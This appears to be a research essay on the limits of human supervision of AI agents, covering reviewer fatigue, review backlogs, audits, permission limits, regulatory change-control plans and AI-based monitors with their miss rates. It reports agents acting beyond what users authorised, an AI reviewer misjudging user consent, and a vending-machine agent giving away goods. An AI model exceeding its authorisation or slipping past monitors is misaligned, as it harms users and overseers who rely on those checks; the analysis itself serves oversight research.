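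These habits are self-reported, so they cannot confirm a figure like 13.6%. But many respondents worked with confidential code or live systems, which makes it harder to attribute all of Anthropic's result to testers who did not care.

### What the reviewer sees

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites another figure from the company, 93%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, which is better evidence that people have stopped checking.

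Users respond very differently when Claude Code shows them a plan, rejecting 39% of those it presents. A plan describes what the agent intends to do for the user, who probably has an opinion about it. The rejection rate suggests that the same people pay more attention when they are asked a question they can answer. It does not show that they are good at finding dangers in plans, because some may have rejected a plan only because they preferred another approach.

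Often a command does not give reviewers enough information to judge whether it is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes an approval prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. In 31 of the 290 reports it examined, an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem. *Shall We Approve?* pairs tasks that have the same request and command, but the command is harmless in one workspace and dangerous in the other. A reviewer who sees only the text cannot tell the two apart, so their sensitivity (d′) for that pair is zero however alert they are. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly criticizes prompts that ask for permission without context, since the user can do little more than guess.

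Even an active reviewer may look for the wrong evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A break would not have helped them, because they were paying attention and believed they had checked enough.

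Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that, besides watching the agent work, the developers set limits in advance, planned work together with the agent and reviewed the results afterwards.

### Loss of skill

Rest can restore attention, but not a skill that has faded over months. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who only monitors a plant may become an inexperienced one. The operator has to take over when the plant behaves abnormally, which requires more skill than usual. People who used to control a plant by hand can draw on that experience when they begin to supervise its automation, but their successors won't have it. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

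In 2025, researchers in Poland reported that experienced doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of their unassisted colonoscopies after their clinics introduced AI to help spot such growths. The study compared periods before and after the change without assigning doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. The doctors were also using AI as an aid rather than supervising an agent. The result is most relevant to a supervisor who has to take over the work.

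In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" through fatigue and loss of skill. They argue that the more people rely on an agent, the less they practice weighing evidence and questioning conclusions. Someone who uses an agent while learning a job may never acquire the skills needed to check the agent's work. Part of their evidence is a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity does not measure whether those people would catch an agent's mistake.

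They also discuss the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This shows that supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to learn how. Some people already protect their skills deliberately. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

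### Better design and how well it works

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that developers and employers should design supervision around what people can do. Among other measures, they propose that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. They also propose that employers plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and make sure that the person who approves an output does not benefit from it.

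Breaks have the clearest experimental support as a remedy for declining attention. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in performance. These tests each covered a single watch, so they do not show what happens over months of supervision.

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer addresses a different problem, the tendency to agree with that answer. This makes sense for a radiologist reading a scan, but it would be slow for a programmer who had to predict each of an agent's commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. Employers might therefore have to require the practice.

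Supervisors can be given planted errors to measure their attention or to try to improve it, and the evidence for measurement is better. Evans and colleagues inserted test mammograms to measure how many cancers the clinic missed, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test. Improving attention this way probably requires many more planted cases. In the example with d′ = 2, raising the share of faulty items from 1% to 10% increases the share of them that the reviewer catches from 10% to 46%, but almost one item in ten would have to be planted. The reviewer would also flag 1.8% of the harmless items instead of 0.05%.

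Planting errors for reviewers to find has had limited success in experiments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tested seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only inserting bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. A deployer could reduce this problem by telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted.

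Employers can also track whether reviewers are spending less time on each decision while approving just as many. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who know about the measure could learn to wait before clicking.

None of these studies shows that a remedy keeps working for months. The nine-month experiment by Evans and colleagues measured missed cancers but did not try to reduce them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call for research on how supervision deteriorates in different workplaces and for tests of the measures they propose. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, similar to the flying that pilots must do without autopilot, but gives no evidence of how much practice would be enough. Breaks, rotation and practice also take reviewers away from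 the queue, so employers who adopt them need more people to review the same amount of work.

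## When there is too much to review

Even a reviewer who never tires or misses a fault needs time for each item. Suppose a company runs 50 AI agents, each agent produces 12 actions an hour that someone has to review, and each review takes two minutes. The agents produce 600 of these actions an hour and one reviewer can clear 30, so the company needs 20 people reviewing full time. With only ten, the backlog grows by 300 actions every hour.

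In general, if actions arrive at a rate of λ an hour and each of c reviewers clears μ an hour, the backlog after t hours is (λ − cμ)t. The backlog grows without limit as long as λ is larger than cμ. After an eight-hour day, the ten reviewers have 2,400 actions waiting, and the last of those will wait another eight hours even if the agents stop overnight.

Twenty reviewers are not quite enough either, because actions rarely arrive evenly and a team with no spare capacity cannot catch up after a busy spell. Under the standard queueing model, in which arrivals and review times vary at random, a 21st reviewer would bring the average wait down to about a minute and a half. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible example of such a rush from April 2025, when two men allegedly carried firearms past the AI scanners at the Melbourne Cricket Ground.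 Staff searched the people the scanners flagged, but they had to deal with a crowd arriving just before a match, and may have stopped believing the alarms because so many were false.

Agents can also run all night. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes a staff of 84, each working 40 hours a week. Half an hour of rest restored the attention of Mackworth's subjects. If the staff alternated half an hour of work with half an hour of rest, it would take 168 people.

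The backlog grows without limit only if the agents keep working while their actions wait for review. If each agent stops until someone approves its action, the queue never exceeds 50, one action per agent, but the company loses output. Suppose each agent works for five minutes between actions. Ten reviewers still approve 300 actions an hour, or six per agent. In each ten-minute cycle, an agent works for five minutes, waits three for a reviewer and stays idle for the two-minute review. The company can reduce this idle time by hiring more reviewers, but also by shortening each review or letting some actions through unreviewed.

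### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a company that faced this choice. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI coding tools to double engineers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

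The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared the change in each one's output with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably caused only part of this. After controlling for whatever affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. They are more sure that AI raised output than of how much it did, because developers chose when to start using it.

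The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The handling of pull requests changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

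Both before and after the surge, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. One would expect this if people have a fixed amount of careful attention to give. Pull requests that did get a written comment also took longer. The slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and still 73 hours in 2026.

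Yet the researchers found no sudden drop in quality. They call the merge rate "essentially flat", which is fair, although the share of pull requests not merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These results complicate any prediction that quality collapses once people stop reading everything. They have at least three possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, the human reviews may never have caught many of the faults that lead to a revert, or the damage may take longer to appear. The data don't show which is right. He and colleagues point out that counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects, as well as outages and code that becomes harder to maintain, and that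 a growing volume of changes dilutes the revert rate. Mistakes in software are also unusually easy to reverse, since a developer can often undo a bad change the next day.

The company's experience supports, in one respect, the claim that people cannot continuously supervise AI systems that keep learning, because its human reviewers did not keep up. The company kept the backlog from growing without limit by letting more and more changes skip human review, relying instead on AI reviewers and, late in the period, on automatic approval.

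The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too, and connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If review takes up a share s of the original time, and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

which can never exceed 1/s. If a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review, s is 0.2, and even instant writing makes the process only five times as fast. Every further gain has to come out of the review.

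### Thirty thousand agents at once

In the company that He and colleagues studied, human developers still submitted most changes. AI laboratories now run agents in much larger numbers. According to OpenAI (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. A researcher who only supervised would have about two and a half hours for every eight hours of an agent's work.

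In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that existing data, which are mostly capability tests, may not show whether people can oversee AI research as it accelerates, and they propose measures that would. Anthropic made a public attempt at such figures in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor screened each action before the agent could carry it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000.

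Reviewing a billion decisions at two minutes each would have taken 33 million hours, a month's work for roughly 208,000 full-time reviewers. At ten seconds each, it would still have taken more than 17,000 reviewers. Four or five people could have examined all of the roughly 21,000 blocked decisions in a month at two minutes each. They would have learned how often the monitor raised a false alarm, but nothing about the dangerous actions it let through.

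Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a second automated system that reviews the agents' activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. These figures come from Anthropic, which says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems so they can monitor such measures themselves.

Reviewers outside software face a similar problem. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects AI eventually to both write and review the papers. This forecast comes from a position paper and is not based on measurements.

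### When a review is worth its cost

A deployer could in principle hire enough reviewers for most of these queues. Whether that makes financial sense depends on four quantities: the chance p that an action is harmful, the share r of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, the loss L when one goes through, and the cost c of a review. Review pays only if

p × r × L > c

A review is worth paying for if it prevents more loss on average than it costs. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour, so a two-minute review costs $2. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. If one price in 50 were a mistake that lost $5, and a reviewer caught 80% of the mistakes, each review would save 0.02 × 0.8 × $5 = $0.08 on average, far less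 than the $2 it costs. Suppose instead that an agent works on a company's live database, where one command in 1,000 would do $100,000 of damage, and that a reviewer would catch half of those commands. Each $2 review would then save $50 on average.

With these chances and this catch rate, the break-even loss is $4,000. It rises to about $14,700 if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment did. A fuller calculation would add the costs of delay and of wrongly blocking harmless actions, which make review harder to justify.

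Learning after release affects what the deployer knows about p. In the earlier insurance example, 90 days without a mistake showed that a frozen system's error rate was below about 0.03%. If a wrong decision costs $5,000, even a perfect reviewer saves at most about $1.70 per claim, and the deployer can reasonably stop reviewing every one. If the system updates nightly, 100 checks per version can only show that the rate is below about 3%, so a review might be worth as much as $150. The true rate may be far lower, but the deployer has less evidence to justify reviewing fewer claims.

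The calculation changes again when the loss falls on outsiders. Suppose $1,000 of the $100,000 in damage falls on the deployer and $99,000 on its customers. A review then saves the deployer an average of $0.50 and its customers $49.50, so a deployer that considers only its own losses will not pay $2 for it. A legislature can make the deployer pay for the whole loss or require the review. But if it only requires the review, a deployer that gains little from catching errors has every reason to comply by hiring the cheapest reviewer and allowing that person a few seconds per case.

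Negligence law already involves a comparison of this kind. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a technical system for tying each agent to a legally responsible person. They note that the burden of an available precaution has to be weighed against the seriousness of harm from an agent acting at scale without human review. In their view, a director could not responsibly deploy such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it, though this does not amount to a duty to review every action.

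Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the oversight provisions of the EU's AI Act suit agents poorly, because deployers want agents that can operate largely without people. Matthias made the same economic point about the pathologist beside the cancer machine. The point has limits, since an agent can still be worth having when an expensive person checks its most dangerous commands, as in the database example.

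### Harm that comes before anyone can react

Money does not help when harm occurs faster than a person can respond. A person watching the system can prevent the harm only if they notice the problem, decide and act before it occurs. Any time the case spends in a queue adds to their response time.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. As Chiodo and colleagues recount, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying them. It first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left, roughly a human reaction time. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit.

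The driver had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone, after 19 minutes without needing to intervene. Someone watching the road might have braked in time, so the crash is not a clear example of a machine too fast to supervise. But the alarm came too late to be useful, and a company that expects its supervisors to respond to warnings has to make sure the warnings come early enough.

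Even when harm develops slowly, a check can be too slow to prevent it. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019, the alarm, which did not use AI, did not give the fire's exact location. Chiodo and colleagues describe how an employee on his third day in the job phoned a guard, who had to climb to the attic to confirm the fire but went up the stairs of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

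If an AI system needs approval before it runs a command, reviewers don't have to rush to stop the damage, because the command does none while it waits. Instead, they have a queue of commands to review. This works for deleting a database but not for steering a car in traffic, where the system can't wait for approval.

Speed also matters less for some agents than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran throughout August, a billion decisions would average about 45 an hour for each agent, or one every 80 seconds. Agents work in bursts, so some sequences are much faster than that. One person could still probably follow one agent much of the time, but there are too few people to do this for every agent.

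### Checking work and doing it

Some work is much easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. The best case is a formal proof, which may take a mathematician or an AI system months to find. Once it is written in a formal language, a small program can verify that each line follows from earlier lines by permitted rules. The check works even if nobody understands why the proof works or trusts whoever wrote it. A person still has to confirm that the proved statement is the one they wanted, which can be difficult when the statement describes what a large program is supposed to do.

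The usual comparison between how long a person takes to check work and how long a person takes to do it can mislead when an agent does the work. If a report takes a person four hours to write and ten minutes to check, one reviewer can keep up with 24 human writers. But an agent that writes such a report in five minutes produces two in the time it takes to check one, which is already more than the reviewer can handle. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a computer checks them, but when a person has to do the checking, making it easy only delays the backlog.

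Many tasks are hard to check. To decide whether a treatment plan or an investment is sound, a reviewer may have to repeat much of the reasoning. If the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge the work, neither extra time nor a second reviewer with the same gap will help. Reviewers then tend to rely on signs of quality that are easier to see. Kostakos says that readers of scientific papers long took clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and thorough description as a sign of thorough method. This shortcut worked while good writing was hard to produce. He proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing, which would remove a misleading cue, but they would still have to judge the research, which is harder.

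The knowledge a reviewer needs also depends on what the deployer asks them to do. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a published set of design patterns in which people choose, correct or take over an AI system's output. Correcting an output requires a person who could have done the task. Recognising that something is wrong and stopping the process can require less expertise, but none of the patterns provides for this. For example, a passenger who can't fly a plane can still notice that its wing is on fire. The difference in required expertise is largest for errors that are obvious once seen, and it shrinks as errors become harder for a non-expert to recognise.

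### How much influence the reviewer has

Even a reviewer with enough time and knowledge may be unable to change much. Chiodo and colleagues analyse this using a concept from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, a program that pauses at certain points, asks an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continues with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. They call a question a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. The person can always halt the program, but halting produces no output, so that option alone does not make a query real.

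| Arrangement | Real queries | Example: planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The program offers one route, which the driver takes or ignores |
| Endpoint action | One, at the very end | The program offers several routes and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, often with no limit set in advance | The program asks who is travelling and when, and may end up suggesting the train |

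Trivial monitoring corresponds to a total function, in which the program alone determines the output for every input. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the program turns the whole problem into one question for an oracle, and the oracle's answer is the result. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can ask further questions based on earlier answers. With the same oracle, a Turing reduction can solve every problem that a many-one reduction can, and some others. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that a person of given ability can contribute most through involved interaction.

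By this standard, a permission prompt gives the reviewer very little influence if refusing ends the task. If the agent responds to a refusal by trying another approach, the prompt is a real query because the reviewer's answer changes what the agent does next. The word "trivial" describes only the reviewer's influence over the result. The veto can still be valuable, since stopping a wrong drug order may save a life. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a person who can only stop the process may have a crucial safety role.

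The theory also does not account for human effort. In computational terms, a program that asks 20 yes-or-no questions is almost equivalent to one that presents all 1,048,576 combinations of answers at the end, but no person can choose sensibly from a list that long. More involved interaction also requires more reviewers. If each action in the 50-agent example required five two-minute answers, the company would need 100 reviewers instead of 20.

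A person can also have formal influence over a decision and never use it. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that lenders' heavy reliance on a credit agency's score amounted to a solely automated decision. A person made the final choice, which looks like endpoint action, but considered only the score. Chiodo and colleagues class this as trivial monitoring, because a program could have done the same. A reviewer who approves everything to keep the queue moving has no more effect than those lenders.

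They also argue that greater influence unavoidably makes it harder to establish whose contribution caused a failure, because after many questions and answers, the person and the program have each affected what the other did next. They support this by analogy with the branching of the computation but do not prove it for any real system. A complete log would help more than they acknowledge, at least if the program is deterministic, because an investigator could rerun it with one answer changed. But the program might then ask different questions, and the investigator could only guess how the person would have answered.

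## What can replace continuous watching

When a deployer cannot have a person review every action, people can still audit a random sample, set limits before the system starts, approve each update, or check how well a second AI system reviews the first. With each method, people make fewer decisions or make them earlier, and each method misses a different kind of fault.

### Auditing a random sample

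Suppose auditors examine a share s of a system's actions, chosen at random after the event. Any one action escapes the audit with probability 1 − s. If the system repeats a fault k times, the chance that every instance escapes is

(1 − s)^k

The table shows how often a 2% audit catches a fault. The last column assumes that auditors recognise only half of the faulty actions they examine, which has the same effect as halving s.

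| Times the fault occurs | Caught by a perfect auditor | Caught by an auditor who recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% |

An audit of a random 2% of actions will probably find a fault that occurs 100 times, but it will miss a single irreversible act, such as deleting a database, 98% of the time. Even if the audit includes the deletion, it will find it only after the data are gone.

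Learning after release can make faults harder to find by auditing a sample of decisions, because a fault may disappear before it has occurred often enough to show up in the sample. If one night's update makes an insurance system mishandle ten claims a day and the next night's update corrects this, a random audit of 2% of claims has an 82% chance of missing the fault. If the fault lasts ten days, the audit will probably find it.

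Auditors don't have to sample every kind of action at the same rate. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions a day, 50 of them irreversible, and the deployer has time for 200 reviews. The deployer could have people approve all 50 irreversible actions beforehand and spend the other 150 reviews on a random sample of the rest. Compared with using all 200 reviews for random sampling, this lowers the chance of catching an ordinary fault that occurs 100 times from 87% to 78%, which seems a small loss. But this works only if software can recognise an irreversible action before it happens.

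Whoever chose an audit's sampling rate and decided what would happen after a bad finding can be held responsible for the audit. A 2% rate may be sensible for refunds, which a company can correct later. Someone who makes it the only safeguard for a system that sets drug doses accepts that nearly every isolated fatal error will get through.

### Limits set in advance

A limit works before harm occurs. Someone decides once what the system may do, and ordinary software enforces that decision on every action. Matthias's lift could have had a rule that sends a car to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever its control program has learned about traffic. The manufacturer would then know, without predicting the program's behaviour, that the executive would not be stuck for half an hour while the lifts were working.

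Spending limits work the same way. If each of 50 agents can spend at most $200 a day, together they cannot spend more than $10,000 a day, however much their behaviour changes. Without a firm limit, an improved version of Anthropic's vending-machine agent lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 when the company tried it at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount. A checkout program that rejected any price below cost would have prevented the giveaway.

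Such a limit has to be enforced outside the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about an agent's access rights. For example, if the agent's database account has no permission to delete anything, nothing the agent learns will change that. Instructions to the model are less dependable, as Shao and colleagues found when they tried to use them to restore a coding agent's refusals.

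Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent limited by both fixed permissions and an AI reviewer. The agent can read and search files without review, and can edit files in the user's project because version control lets the user inspect and undo those edits. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which has more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or switching off logs. These rules are less dependable than withheld permissions because a model has to interpret them. Anthropic also removes some permissions that users granted earlier, including unrestricted use of the command line, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. It admits that its list of such permissions can never be complete.

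Limits can also determine which decisions a person has to make. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose that AI systems act alone on routine work such as data entry, make proposals under human supervision for moderate risks such as content moderation, and only assist people with high-risk work such as surgery. The moderate category is difficult because a large platform has far more posts than people can examine. Mandatory supervision there would bring back the queue of decisions waiting for human review.

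Limits on what a system may do don't prevent harm from the actions they allow. An insurance system with permission to reject claims can reject the wrong ones without breaking any rule. Stricter limits would reduce this harm but also make the system less useful. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to delete anything can't clean up old files.

There also needs to be a way to stop the system, preferably one that doesn't depend on somebody noticing a problem. In Anthropic's auto mode, the agent stops and asks the user after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is available, the software ends the process. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If these mistakes were independent, the chance of three harmless actions in a row being blocked would be about one in 16 million, so a run of three almost certainly has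 a cause other than chance. That cause could still be harmless, such as the agent retrying a safe command that the reviewer keeps misjudging. The limit of 20 would interrupt an agent doing only harmless work after about 5,000 reviewed actions.

When a deployer limits what an AI system can do, whoever grants a permission or sets a cap can answer for that decision. The decision is easier to investigate than a missed warning if the deployer records who made it and why.

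### Approving updates instead of actions

The insurance system in the earlier example changes only once a night, so one person could study the test results for each new version and decide whether to release it. Medical device regulators have developed a form of this approach in which much of the approval happens years before the update.

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Frequent retraining would be impractical if each new version needed its own application. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

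According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making and testing them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates, and sets the criteria that a new version must meet;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

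The FDA's current version, from August 2025, keeps these parts. The guidance is not binding, but statute sets the consequences of departing from an authorised plan. A significant departure will probably require a new application, and selling the device without one can lead the FDA to seize it or seek an injunction. A plan must also keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer cannot use it to turn a skin-cancer detector into a general diagnostic system.

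A plan may let software install changes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The agency advises manufacturers to set boundaries for these updates and to say whether all devices will change together or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. If software installs any version that passes the tests, without a person releasing each one, the last human decision may be the approval of the plan.

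A plan requires a range of acceptable performance and a way to check that each version stays within it. The manufacturer does not have to predict everything the system will learn. Matthias claims that manufacturers lack control because they cannot foresee what a machine will experience, but under a plan they still control which versions reach patients, even if nobody can explain how the versions' weights differ. However, the tests detect only the failures they measure. For example, the customer-service agent suddenly began granting refunds after 50 stable rounds.

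One company has used a plan to update Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. Fibresolve is locked, meaning it does not change between approved updates, so this example supports controlled retraining more than continuous learning.

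Few manufacturers have such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, included one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported a later study which also found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using them. *AEGIS* notes that manufacturers generally still lock their models after authorisation, and that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, which is not a reportable event. So there is little evidence about how well the plans would work for a device that keeps changing by itself.

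The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, explains when later changes require a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change, but exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

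Article 15(4) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. This requirement could apply to a system that learns from careless human approvals, but only if those approvals reinforce biased outputs.

These rules have no record of use yet. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. The narrower the definition, the more often they must repeat the assessment. But approval under a very broad definition would provide little assurance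 about any particular version, so an authority that accepts one gives up much of the control that the exception is supposed to preserve.

Even a well-tested update to one system can cause harm through other systems that use its output. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system rates the risk of surgery and others use its ratings to advise on anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds after the operation. The first system's provider releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Its ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The person who approves the update has to ask which other systems use the ratings, and may not have access to those systems.

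AI agents that learn by storing notes fit this arrangement poorly. An agent that writes a note after every task changes with every task, so approving each change would again give people too much to review. The deployer could keep new notes out of use until someone has tested them in a batch, but the agent would then learn more slowly. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Planning changes in advance is also difficult for medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that the EU may introduce change control plans for these devices, but that manufacturers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate the necessary changes when they apply.

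### Review by another AI system

An AI reviewer can examine every action before it takes effect, which none of the other arrangements allows at this scale. In Anthropic's auto mode, a fast filter examines each action first, and a slower stage reasons about anything the filter flags. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data outside.

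| | Real actions wrongly blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic chose this balance, so someone at the company can answer for it. The 17% is a rough estimate from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All these figures come from Anthropic, which advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

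Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. One person could examine those 483 blocked actions in two working days, at two minutes each. The reviewer would allow the other 17 dangerous actions, along with about 99,500 harmless ones. A random audit of 2% of the allowed actions would have only a 29% chance of including any of the 17, and all 17 would already have taken effect by then.

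A second AI reviewer helps only to the extent that it catches dangerous actions the first one misses. If each misses 17% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, both miss 2.9%. If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 8.5%, and if they always make the same mistakes, they still miss 17%. Two models from the same company, or trained on similar data, may well make many of the same mistakes, but Anthropic's figures do not measure this. Its experiment with paid testers suggests that some commands are hard for any reviewer, since people stopped about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

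The agent and its reviewer can also make the same mistake. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An agent that exceeds its instructions may have misread them in the same way. This could partly explain why the reviewer missed more of the real unauthorised actions than of the artificial leaks, although the two sets also tested different dangers. The vending-machine project also had a second AI agent, acting as chief executive, but the system still gave away the PlayStation.

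A reviewer that keeps learning would itself need supervision. The deployer can avoid this by keeping the reviewer fixed while the agent learns. But the reviewer's miss rate depends on what the agent attempts, which can change, so someone has to keep checking samples of the actions the reviewer allows. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 allowed actions is dangerous, auditors would have to check about 300,000 of them and find none that are dangerous. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours.

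An AI reviewer cannot answer for its mistakes, so responsibility depends on who chose it and on what evidence. In auto mode, Anthropic supplies the model and the general instructions, while the user can change which systems count as trusted, what to block and which exceptions to allow. If the reviewer permits a harmful deletion, the fault could lie in how Anthropic balanced misses against false alarms or in an exception the user added. A deployer that adopts the reviewer without looking at its error rates has also made a choice, even if not deliberately.

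### Control through design and release

None of these arrangements amounts to continuous supervision, so people still cannot continuously supervise systems that act too fast or too often. But they keep some control, because they decide what the system can reach, which versions to release, how much to audit and when the system must stop. Whether these earlier decisions are enough to blame them for what the system does is a separate moral question.

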